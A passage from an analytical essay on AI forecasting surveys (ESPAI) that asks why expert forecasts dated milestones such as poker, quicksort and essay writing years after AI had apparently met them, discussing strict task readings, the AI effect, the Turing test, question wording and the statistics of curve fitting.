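| ESPAI 2023 | Grouping unfamiliar images | 2021 | 2028 or earlier | Moderate, as in 2022 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Simple Python code | 2021 | 2028 or earlier, probably about 2025 | Disputed, as in 2022 |
| ESPAI 2023 | High-school history essay | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Disputed: a teacher gave some ChatGPT essays low marks |
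| ESPAI 2023 | Three kinds of factual question | November 2022 | 2028 or earlier | Moderate: "better than an expert" is a high bar for two of them |
| ESPAI 2023 | Sorting long lists; explaining game moves | November 2022 | 2033 or earlier | Weak: judges disagreed about what the tasks require |
| Forecasting Research Institute 2025 | Matching a top team on the virology test | Probably within months of the survey | 2030 | Strong on scoring, less certain on the comparison with a team |
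| Cybernews 2026 | AGI | No agreed date | Perhaps three to five years away | None: researchers disagree about whether it exists |

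## The view that the milestones had not really been reached

Researchers who predicted that AI would reach the poker milestone in 2027 were mistaken only if AI had already done what the question described. Alexander called it "hard and subjective" to say when AI first achieved something, and his judges sometimes applied a looser standard than the questions' wording.

Two of the milestones that they credited to ChatGPT require a system to answer "any" easily searched question better than an expert with internet access, "having found the answers on the internet". At its release ChatGPT could not search the internet and often made facts up, so it failed both tasks as literally worded. A lab might still have been able to build a system that passed. In December 2021 OpenAI had described WebGPT, a model that did search the web, and raters preferred its answers 56% of the time to those of the people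 who had trained it. But those people weren't experts on each topic, so the respondents' forecasts for these two milestones are defensible.

AI researchers also regularly see these systems fail, so they may read "any question" and "better than an expert" more strictly than someone who tries a few prompts and is impressed. If so, some of the late dates reflect this stricter and perhaps more accurate reading of the task. This defence is stronger for some tasks than for others.

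### Poker

The full description of the poker milestone is "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The series' best-known event is the Main Event, a no-limit Texas hold'em tournament with thousands of entrants. Everyone starts with the same number of chips, players are out when they lose them all, and the last one left wins. The compulsory bets, called blinds, rise on a schedule.

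Pluribus played under very different conditions. In the main experiment in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), it played 10,000 hands online against five human professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million. All six players started every hand with 100 big blinds (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet), and the blinds never rose. The professionals could take as long as they liked over each decision, and most played several tables at once. Their pay depended on their average winnings per hand, to imitate an ordinary cash game.

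Pluribus won 47.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25.0 thousandths. Facebook AI, which built the system with Carnegie Mellon University, put this at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. The result was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.028), but only on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence that Pluribus was better. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.056. This is good but not overwhelming evidence that Pluribus was better, even after a correction that removed much of the luck.

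In another experiment, a single professional faced five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias played 5,000 hands each and together lost 32.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, though Ferguson's loss could easily have been chance. In *Pluribus*, a Reddit post that collects reports on the matches, gwern adds that Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, later lost so little that his match was effectively a draw. One commenter in the thread had spoken to a professional who took part and who thought the program "definitely had holes". Elias had also found weaknesses in an early version, but after the researchers retrained it he said he couldn't find any.

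A tournament requires different strategy from these matches. Someone with ten big blinds left has to play very differently from someone with a hundred, and Pluribus was trained for a hundred. Prize money also makes survival valuable in itself, so a good tournament player sometimes refuses a bet that would win chips on average, which Pluribus never had to do. A researcher who knew all this could reasonably say in 2022 that no AI had shown it could win the World Series of Poker.

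The defence is weaker than it looks, though, because "well enough to win" makes sense only if it means playing about as well as the people who win. Pluribus's opponents included two of them, Ferguson (the 2000 champion) and Greg Merson (2012). The phrase can't mean that the system would probably win, because luck decides so much in a field of thousands that even the best player in the world would lose almost every year. The 2003 winner, Chris Moneymaker, was an accountant who had qualified through a cheap online tournament.

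The question was also whether a top lab could build such a system within a year. Brown and Sandholm trained Pluribus on a single 64-core machine without graphics processors, and Brown wrote at the time that making a superhuman poker program had become "quite inexpensive". Extending the method to unequal stacks and prize money would have taken work, but a rich lab would very likely have had a better than even chance of managing it by 2027. The judges' verdict on poker therefore still seems right, even though their example doesn't match the milestone exactly.

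### Quicksort

The respondents have a better case on quicksort. The task is to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", and respondents had to suppose that the system was "given only" a specification of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort.

Whether Codex reached the milestone in 2021 depends on what "given only" covers. If it covers just the user's request, Codex met the milestone easily. If it covers everything the system has ever seen about sorting, Codex is disqualified, because OpenAI trained it on public code from 54 million repositories, which must have contained many copies of quicksort. On that reading, the system has to work out the algorithm by watching it run, not reproduce it from training data. Some researchers were pursuing that problem when AI Impacts wrote the question in 2016, and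 the neighbouring task on sorting long lists cites a system that learned from step-by-step records of a program's execution. This is why Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts doubted that language models should count.

Some other descriptions on the list limit training explicitly. The Go task allows training on only as many games as a human professional has played, and the image-grouping task requires training on completely different classes. The quicksort task has no such explicit limit, which may mean that none was intended, but "given only" could be a looser way of setting one.

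By 2021 a model could write some simple programs it had never seen, from a description and often a few examples. When OpenAI introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues tested it on 164 short programming problems that they had written by hand so that the answers would not be in the training data. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, and 70.2% when it could make a hundred attempts at each. Nobody seems to have removed all the sorting code from a training set to see whether a model would rediscover quicksort, and it is unclear whether a lab could have made that work by mid-2023.

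ChatGPT was no better than Codex by the strict standard, since it too had learned from existing code. Respondents who held to that standard had little reason to change their dates after its release. Yet in the 2023 survey the predicted wait shrank by about two and a half years, and respondents expected this task soonest of all 39. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that most respondents understood the task as writing ordinary code on request. If so, the strict reading would justify a few respondents' forecasts in 2022 but leave the median mostly unexplained.

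### The history essay

The essay milestone requires an AI to write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". AI had not met it when the 2022 survey closed, so the dispute is mainly about the 2023 round.

The description alone isn't enough to settle whether the essay milestone had been reached, because it doesn't specify which teacher would give the high grades, in what kind of school, or on what share of attempts. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take for college credit and which includes essays. OpenAI hired qualified outside contractors to mark the essays. This made it at least very plausible, seven months before the 2023 survey, that a leading lab could produce an essay good enough for a high grade, though a sceptic could still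 say that an exam essay isn't the same as one written for a class.

The requirement about plagiarism detectors may have changed in meaning even though its wording stayed the same. In 2016 a plagiarism detector was software that compared an essay with existing texts, and a newly generated essay would usually pass. In April 2023 Turnitin, whose software many schools use, added a tool meant to recognise AI writing. A respondent that October could easily have thought that an essay now had to pass this check as well, although such tools were unreliable and OpenAI had withdrawn its own that July because of its inaccuracy. The essay's 50% date moved slightly later between the two surveys, which fits this explanation but also fits several others.

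### Vague wording, strict readings and drifting standards

These disputes involve separate problems that are easy to confuse. The essay milestone is vaguely defined, so reasonable people can read "high grades" differently, and no fact about AI will settle who is right. Vagueness alone should spread the answers out, with some people saying AI has already done the task and others saying it is years away, but it doesn't make dates too late.

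A strict reading of a milestone, fixed in advance, makes forecast dates later, but there is nothing wrong with it. A researcher who believed in both 2016 and 2022 that the quicksort task excluded systems trained on sorting code was consistent, but was answering a different question from the graders.

Definitional drift occurs when the standard for a milestone rises after a machine has met it, so that the achievement stops counting. This would be a serious problem for forecasting, because experts could keep predicting the same milestone forever without having to admit that it had been reached.

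Drift in how respondents read the wording would explain more for poker than for any other task. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of reaching the milestone in three years and a 90% chance in five and a half, or by about the start of 2022. If the wording had always implied something far beyond Pluribus, the 2016 dates should have been late too. Instead, the predicted wait grew to five years once a machine had beaten the professionals.

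The rest of the survey offers little evidence that respondents raised their standards once AI had met a milestone. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for poker moved later by eight years, more than for any other task. But the date for mastering Go from about as many games as a human plays moved later by seven and a half years, and the date for folding laundry by five and a half, although AI had done neither. The date for Quicksort, which Codex had met in the meantime, moved earlier by a year. The judges also credited ChatGPT with meeting five milestones between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If respondents had raised their standards in response, the dates for those milestones should have moved later, but four of the five moved earlier.

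### The AI effect

Writers on AI have described this drift in standards for decades. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrote that once someone has programmed a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as an essential part of real thinking. He credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Pamela McCorduck described the same reaction in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field. The tendency is now called the AI effect.

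Hofstadter later gave an unusually clear example of it. In the same book he guessed that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat everyone at chess. In February 1996, just after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He had changed his view of what chess shows about thinking, but he didn't dispute that the machine had won. If someone had asked him in 1997 when a computer would beat the world champion in a match, he could easily have answered that one already had.

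The best experimental evidence comes from psychology. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, had noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories at Go tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do. Their paper *The AI Effect* (2023) reported five studies with 5,111 participants. They listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using language, using logic and recognising faces, while the other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. The 200 people they surveyed to check this division saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others.

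In the main test reported in Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), about 800 people read one of two articles. Half read about an AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Further studies checked whether participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or reacting to any non-human thing described in human terms. In the last study, merely mentioning progress in AI produced the effect.

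This shows that news about AI can change what people emphasise about themselves, but not that they withdraw credit from machines. Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes humans share with AI, but participants who read about AI did not rate logic as any less essential to being human. Such a downgrade would have been the result closest to definitional drift, since it would have meant that an ability lost importance once machines had it.

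There are other reasons to be cautious about applying this to ESPAI. The participants weren't AI researchers, and nobody asked them whether a machine had completed a particular task. A single article about AI would also tell someone who publishes at machine learning conferences little that is new. Santoro and Monin themselves wonder whether people will get used to AI's advances and stop reacting this way. If so, researchers are probably more used to them than anyone.

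Experiments on art and writing come closer to the judgments that some milestones require. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, in which people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. The difference was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports a similar bias for writing. A respondent with this bias might well think that AI songs or stories fall short. But the bias is present from the start and needn't grow after AI succeeds, so it explains strict standards better than drifting ones. Several ESPAI tasks are also designed to avoid it. For example, an AI song passes if experienced listeners can't tell it from a new Taylor Swift song, even if they would have liked it less knowing that AI had made it.

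### The Turing test

The Turing test has a much longer record of forecasts than any ESPAI milestone, and people often cite it as a standard that moved. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would do well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes.

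Turing did not expect a machine to pass every version of his test by 2000. In a 1952 BBC discussion, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed, and said it would take at least a hundred years. His two forecasts were about half a century apart because they concerned tests of different difficulty.

Later forecasts also had their own rules. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their version requires three judges to interview each candidate for two hours. The two Metaculus questions about general AI that Alexander discusses both include a Turing test and also require the AI to be able to explain its choices to the judges.

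In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because it had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. This was consistent with Turing's prediction that judges would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time. But the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge, and few AI researchers accepted the announcement.

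Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego ran a much more careful experiment. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they had undergraduates and paid online participants talk to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then choose which was human. If participants could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

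| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to act as a particular kind of young person | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without those instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without those instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without those instructions | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual human. They identified the machine correctly only 27% of the time, which easily beat Turing's 1950 figure. When GPT-4.5 was not instructed to play a character, they identified it correctly 64% of the time, which just met that figure.

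Some critics replied that five minutes is too short, that the instructions accounted for much of the result, or that fooling ordinary people is too easy, since a program from the 1960s does it almost a quarter of the time. Others said that the test measures imitation and has little to do with intelligence. Jones and Bergen partly agree with the last point, and describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is.

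Most of these objections are older than the result. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their two-hour rule in 2002, and the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued around 1980 that a machine could hold a convincing conversation without understanding anything. People who have held those views throughout are applying a standard they fixed in advance. The charge of moving the goalposts fits people who accepted a five-minute test before 2025 and rejected it afterwards. There are surely some, but it isn't clear from the public argument how many. The experiment did settle that AI has passed the version of the test Turing actually forecast, about 25 years later than he expected.

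### A forecast about mathematics papers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, has described from her own experience how a milestone can become unclear just as AI reaches it. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed things that AI probably would not be able to do by the end of the year. One, to which she gave about a 20% chance, was writing from scratch a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. She foresaw that some forecasts would be hard to check, and said she would then rely on friends who understood current AI well.

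Cotra (2026) at first decided that her forecast had been beaten when, that summer, AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. In *Hurtling through 2026*, her August review of ten such forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, she found the matter more ambiguous, because several people had told her that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper by themselves. She concluded that the forecast had been "beaten in spirit", since she had been thinking mostly of the mathematics when she made it. But she noted that AI agents still wrote so badly that a strict judge might not count the milestone as reached even by the end of the year.

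Nobody raised the standard, because the forecast included "write a paper" from the beginning, but that requirement didn't matter until AI could do the mathematics and not the explaining. People tend to think of a task as a single thing, and then AI first does the part they thought was hard. ESPAI's version would cause disagreement for a different reason. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems, including coming up with the theorems. That doesn't require a good explanation, but solving questions that human mathematicians had already posed wouldn't be enough. In August 2026, someone could consistently have thought that either milestone had been reached and the other had not.

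Another of Cotra's forecasts, that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party, was hard to score because what AI can do may differ from what people have seen it do. Every component seemed to exist, but she found no documented example. She asked two AI models to help with the scoring. One answer was that it had probably happened without anyone reporting it, and the other was that it hadn't happened. She marked the forecast unclear.

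### How much a low bar and a test score leave open

ESPAI asks only what a top lab could build within a year, so the respondents were wrong in some of these cases even on a strict reading of the task. A defender of the 2022 poker date has to show that the features Pluribus lacked were too hard for a top lab to add within a year.

Milestones with a score leave even less to argue about. Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In July several systems earned a perfect 42 out of 42, and she called the forecast "decisively achieved". By contrast, the birthday party and mathematics paper milestones each needed a paragraph of discussion.

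People become less impressed by scores over time. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that about five years ago OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model got 55% on a test of basic word problems, close to the 60% scored by a group of children aged nine to twelve. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, remembers jumping up and down "for things that we would laugh at now". The result no longer seems impressive, but nobody claims that the model scored less than 55%. The AI effect can make a milestone seem less significant without making people doubt that a machine reached it.

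If generous grading were the main reason for late dates, experts should do much better on milestones that are hard to reinterpret. But they dated the virology test milestone to 2030 even though it was defined by a score. In a more extreme example from mathematics, ESPAI respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Mint reports that an OpenAI model had solved one by October 2026. This was a bad forecast rather than a mistake about what AI could already do. One can argue over whether the model worked "without more input from humans", as the description requires, but that wouldn't account for an error of more than two decades.

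However, these clear cases may make experts look worse at forecasting than they are. Cotra points out that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. Developers can train a model to pass an exam with definite answers much more easily than to plan a wedding with a hundred guests. So the milestones whose achievement is hardest to dispute are also the ones AI is most likely to reach early.

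## The view that the questionnaire produces the answer

Respondents to the 2022 survey gave numbers, which analysts converted into dates. The wording of the question, the range of possible answers and the analysts' calculations could each have made the dates later. If these account for most of the error, the late dates are poor evidence about what researchers know, and a better questionnaire would correct them.

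### A question about the future

AI Impacts asked half of the respondents to its 2022 questionnaire "How many years until you think the following AI tasks will be feasible", with three blank boxes marked "years" under each task. This question only makes sense if AI can't do the task yet. If you ask someone how many years remain until a friend's wedding, they will assume the friend isn't married.

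The form had no "already feasible" option and no note telling respondents that they could enter zero. Anyone who wanted to object had to use an optional comment box after the last task. The order of the questions also directed attention to the future, since the tasks came in the fifth of seven parts, after questions about machines that outperform people at everything. The opening page asked for "current best guesses", which gave respondents little reason to look up what AI can already do.

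Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to accept what a question takes for granted. For *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a film of a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a car was going "when it passed the barn", though the film had no barn, and asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

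Survey respondents also tend to assume that a question makes sense. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a made-up "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion. People seldom volunteer an answer that the form doesn't offer. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list of options, but only 4.6% gave an answer of that kind when there was no list.

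These experiments make it likely that some researchers who knew about Pluribus didn't enter zero, even though ESPAI's respondents were scientists answering a numerical question in private, and zero is easier to think of than an unlisted view about children. Alexander reports that a few respondents did enter zero for finished tasks. Grace and colleagues don't give the number in their preprint on the 2023 round, but they have released the anonymised answers, so anyone could count the zeros.

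The survey's data-cleaning rules may also have lost some answers saying that a milestone had already been reached. The researchers removed answers that weren't numbers unless the meaning was clear, and they replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100 million years. They describe no similar rule for "already done". They also converted calendar years into waiting times by subtracting 2023, so a respondent who typed "2019" for poker would have had a wait of minus four years. There were probably few such answers, but losing them would remove exactly the people who knew that a milestone had been reached.

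Respondents could have skipped a task that seemed silly, but few skipped anything. Even the question they skipped most often in 2023, about automating the job of AI researcher, got an answer from 90.3% of those who saw it.

The main problem with this explanation is that the error is too large. A researcher who thinks AI already plays poker well enough, but feels that zero isn't a proper answer, would write half a year or one year, not five. Reluctance to enter zero could raise the median from zero to about one year. To reach five, many respondents would also have had to conclude that the organisers meant some harder task. That may have happened with poker, but it can't explain the equally late dates for the five tasks that ChatGPT met months after the survey. Those tasks were still unmet when the survey was taken, so "how many years until" was a fair question.

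The fixed-years form offers a way to test this, because someone who thinks AI has already done a task can naturally write 100% in all three boxes. Respondents are willing to do so. Adamczewski found that in the 2023 answers about retail salespeople, more than a quarter of respondents gave 100% for 50 years ahead. If the other form's wording is the main cause, the typical fixed-years answer for poker within ten years should be close to 100%. If it is 70% or 80%, the wording can't be the main cause. Grace and colleagues don't report fixed-years answers for individual tasks.

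### No answer below zero

The lowest answer anyone can give is zero years. In 2022, a respondent who thought AI had mastered poker in 2012 and one who thought it had done so in 2021 both had to write zero, while one who expected it in 2030 could write eight. Errors about milestones already reached can therefore only be too late, so the fact that they all were is not in itself evidence that researchers underrate AI.

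Random error alone would produce a late date if the answers were averaged, but not if the median were used. Suppose ten researchers have vague but unbiased impressions of when AI became good enough at poker: 2011, 2014, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2024 and 2027. The mean is 2019, the right year. In 2022 someone asks them how many years remain. Eight of them write zero, one writes two and one writes five. The mean wait is 0.7 years, even though the group has no bias, while the median wait is zero.

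The first row below shows these answers, and the other rows show what happens as fewer people write zero.

| Ten invented answers, in years | How many say zero | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5 | 8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 5, 10 | 6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10 | 2 | 4.8 | 5 |

The median stays in the future unless more than half of the group says zero. In a group of ten, that takes six people, because with only five zeros the usual convention puts the median halfway between zero and the next answer. In the third row, four people in ten know that AI has done the task, but the group's median date is still two and a half years away.

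Random error can't explain why the majority was wrong, though. If a group's errors are balanced around the true date, at least half of its members place the milestone on or before that date, and if AI has already met the milestone, those members should all answer zero. AI had met the poker milestone three years before the survey, so a researcher could have dated it two years too late and still answered correctly. The median answer was five years, which means that at least half of the answers were five or more, so something must have pushed most respondents toward later dates. It could have been the wording, ignorance of the result or a general tendency to expect slow progress.

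### How three answers become a curve

The organisers fit a gamma distribution with two parameters to each person's answers. One stretches the curve along the time axis, and the other, called the shape, sets whether the probability rises fastest at the start or after a delay.

The simplest case is the exponential distribution, which is a gamma with shape 1. It gives the probability that a task is feasible by year $t$ as

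$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a faster rise. Suppose that a respondent in the fixed-years half gives poker a 90% chance within ten years. Then $e^{-10\lambda} = 0.1$, so $\lambda = \ln 10 / 10$. The curve reaches 50% when $e^{-\lambda t} = 0.5$, which gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} = \frac{10 \ln 2}{\ln 10} \approx 3.0 \text{ years}$$

The respondent may have meant that AI can almost certainly do this and perhaps already does, leaving 10% in case the organisers meant something harder. The analysis turns this answer into a 50% date three years away. More confident answers bring the date closer but still leave it in the future. The last column below repeats the calculation for a gamma distribution with shape 4, which rises slowly at first.

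| Chance given for year 10 | 50% date, exponential | 50% date, gamma with shape 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 years | 5.5 years |
| 95% | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 99% | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |

The two curves in the first row give almost the same probabilities at the times the survey asks about. Both give 90% at year 10, and at year 20 the exponential gives 99% and the other gives 99.9%. Writing 100 instead of 99 for year 20 can therefore move a respondent's 50% date by two years or more, though probably no one means much by that difference.

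The underlying problem is that the fixed-years form covers no period shorter than ten years. A respondent who thinks AI did something in 2019 and one who is certain AI will do it by 2031 would both answer 100%, 100% and 100%. When a milestone has already been reached, these answers don't show whether the respondent knows that, and the choice of curve determines the date.

The fixed-probabilities form has a different problem when a respondent enters zero years for all three probabilities. Every gamma curve starts from zero probability, so they all fit her answers equally badly, and the fitting procedure has no basis for choosing one. The analysts would have to replace her zeros with some small positive number or leave her out. The cleaning rules Grace and colleagues describe don't cover this case. If the analysts left such respondents out, the published curves for finished tasks would be too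 late for purely technical reasons.

*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) lists the median answers to each form before any curve was fitted, which gives some idea of how much the curves matter in practice. For poker, the fixed-years medians were 70%, 90% and 99%. An exponential curve through the first of these comes within about a percentage point of the other two and reaches 50% after 5.8 years. The median answer from the other half of respondents was three years. The combined forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) was 3.6 years, so the fixed-years half probably added some months.

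For Angry Birds, by contrast, the combined curves gave an earlier date than the direct answers, three years away instead of four. Researchers thought this task the closest to certain within ten years, and its fixed-years medians started at 90% for ten years ahead, as in the worked example.

Averaging can also make a date earlier. In the third row of invented answers above, the median was 2.5 years. If each person who didn't say zero gets an exponential curve and the four zeros count as certainty from the start, the averaged curve begins at 40% and reaches 50% after about 1.1 years. In the last row, which has two zeros, the date moves from 5 years to about 3.3. So a sizeable minority of zeros should make ESPAI's published date for a finished task earlier than the median, provided that data cleaning doesn't remove them. Very distant answers and the fixed-years half have the opposite effect.

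### How far the form can move a date

ESPAI provides strong evidence that the form of a question affects the answers, because the organisers assigned the forms at random. In 2023, the HLMI dates from the two forms were 17 years apart. The fitted curves don't create this gap, since the two forms also differ in Adamczewski's tables of unprocessed answers. The median respondent to one form gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent to the other gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

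The same thing happened with most individual tasks in 2016. For 27 of the 32 tasks, the medians that AI Impacts lists can be compared without fitting curves. The fixed-years answers were later for 18 of these, the same for six and earlier for three. For writing a history essay, the fixed-years group gave AI a 25% chance within ten years, while the other group gave it an even chance within seven.

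The two forms are logically equivalent, as Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017, because respondents give points on the same curve in both. They estimated that in 2016 the fixed-probabilities form made a respondent's HLMI date about 30% sooner, after allowing for gender, seniority, citations and region. It is unsettled why the fixed-years form gives later dates. One possible explanation is that the years printed in the question act as anchors.

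The gap is even larger between two descriptions of the end point. ESPAI asks some respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the 2023 respondents put HLMI in 2047 and full automation in 2116, about 70 years apart. The gap was more than a century in 2022 and 77 years in 2016.

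Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two versions of the question produced different dates. The occupations version first asked respondents to date the automation of four particular jobs, then to name a job that would be among the last automated, which may have drawn their attention to the difficulties. Only the HLMI version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible.

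Readers of the survey have made that last mistake too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on forecasting methods, describes the full-automation date as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists writing about the question can misread it this way, so can a researcher hurrying through a 16-minute questionnaire.

Some respondents misunderstood the form. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance of a task being feasible within 10 years than within 20. Grace and colleagues removed those answers. They also removed some answers that added up to 100%, because the respondents seemed to be dividing 100% among the three periods. They would have caught someone who divided it into 70, 20 and 10, because those numbers fall, but someone who wrote 30, 30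 and 40 would have stayed in the data and looked more pessimistic than they were.

These effects are large, but they concern events that respondents placed decades away, about which hardly anyone has a firm belief. The form of the question should matter much less when people know the answer. For example, asking for a probability wouldn't move anyone's date for the first moon landing by 17 years. So if the form of the question strongly affected the dates for poker, that would also suggest that most respondents didn't have the answer in mind.

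### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski examined each choice in the 2023 analysis to see which ones changed the results. He found faults in the curve fitting. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. Grace and colleagues also chose the best curve using a method that treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

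When a fit went badly wrong in this way, the curve always missed the respondent's 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% answer, which is the one that matters for a 50% date. Adamczewski then replaced the gamma curves with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

Other choices mattered more. He took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean and pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, reasoning that both concern the same event.

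| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Taking the median instead of the mean narrows the forecast a great deal, because a few people with extremely distant dates no longer keep the curve low for centuries. It affects the 50% dates much less. When he kept the two questions separate, the median and the mean gave very similar 50% dates, so the move to 2073 comes mainly from pooling the questions. He had very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

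Adamczewski's results are limited evidence against the idea that curve fitting produces the late dates. He tested HLMI, full automation and four occupations, none of which machines had achieved. The fitting problems near zero would appear only with tasks machines could already do, and he didn't test those.

### The answers that need no curve

The simplest way to settle the role of the fitted curves is to look at answers that don't use them. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities half gave the number of years until a milestone had an even chance of being reached, so their median answer is a 50% date without any fitting or averaging. The dates in Alexander's table for 2022 appear to be medians of this kind. If they are, the five years for poker and the three years each for quicksort and image grouping don't depend on gamma distributions, and they come from the question format that tends to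 give earlier dates.

A second piece of evidence doesn't depend on how Alexander made his table. The shrinking waits that Grace and colleagues found in the fixed-probabilities answers between 2022 and 2023 are changes in trimmed means, which are averages taken after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends. For quicksort, the mean fell by 2.5 years. Since the 2023 mean can't have been below zero, the 2022 mean must have been at least 2.5 years, for a task that Codex had done in 2021. By the same reasoning, the 2022 mean was at least 1.0 year for poker and 0.2 years for image grouping. The true figures were probably a good deal higher, since the 2023 answers weren't all zero.

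Because of the lower limit, a trimmed mean can be above zero even when most people answer zero, so this calculation can't show that the majority was wrong. It does show that the late quicksort date didn't come from a few absurd answers or from the analysts.

The 2016 survey is also evidence against the form being the main cause. Its respondents filled in the same boxes, and their answers went through the same kind of curve fitting, yet their dates weren't skewed early or late. The form therefore can't have added several years to every forecast. It could still have distorted answers once some of the tasks were finished, because only then did "how many years until" become misleading.

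That leaves the wording as the strongest part of this explanation, and the organisers could test it easily. They could add a box marked "already feasible" to a random half of the questionnaires and compare the answers for poker and quicksort. If most people given the box ticked it, the wording would largely explain the late medians. If most still wrote three or five years, the researchers really did think the tasks lay ahead.

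## The view that experts did not know what AI could already do

If most respondents in 2022 really thought that winning at poker was still years away, the simplest explanation is that they hadn't heard of Pluribus. AI is a large field, and someone who trains image classifiers has no professional reason to follow research on card games. If this is why the dates were late, the errors should shrink once a result becomes famous, and they should vanish when the organisers tell respondents what the best system can do.

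### Four tasks drawn at random

The ESPAI list covers translation, speech, robotics, video games, theorem proving, programming and pop music, and few people publish on more than one or two of these. Since the survey assigns tasks at random, a vision researcher might have to forecast dates for a poker win, a history essay, a LEGO robot and a Go program. If one author in a hundred works on games like poker, about one specialist would have dated the poker task in 2022 and two or three in 2023, so the group's date would reflect almost entirely the opinion of non-specialists.

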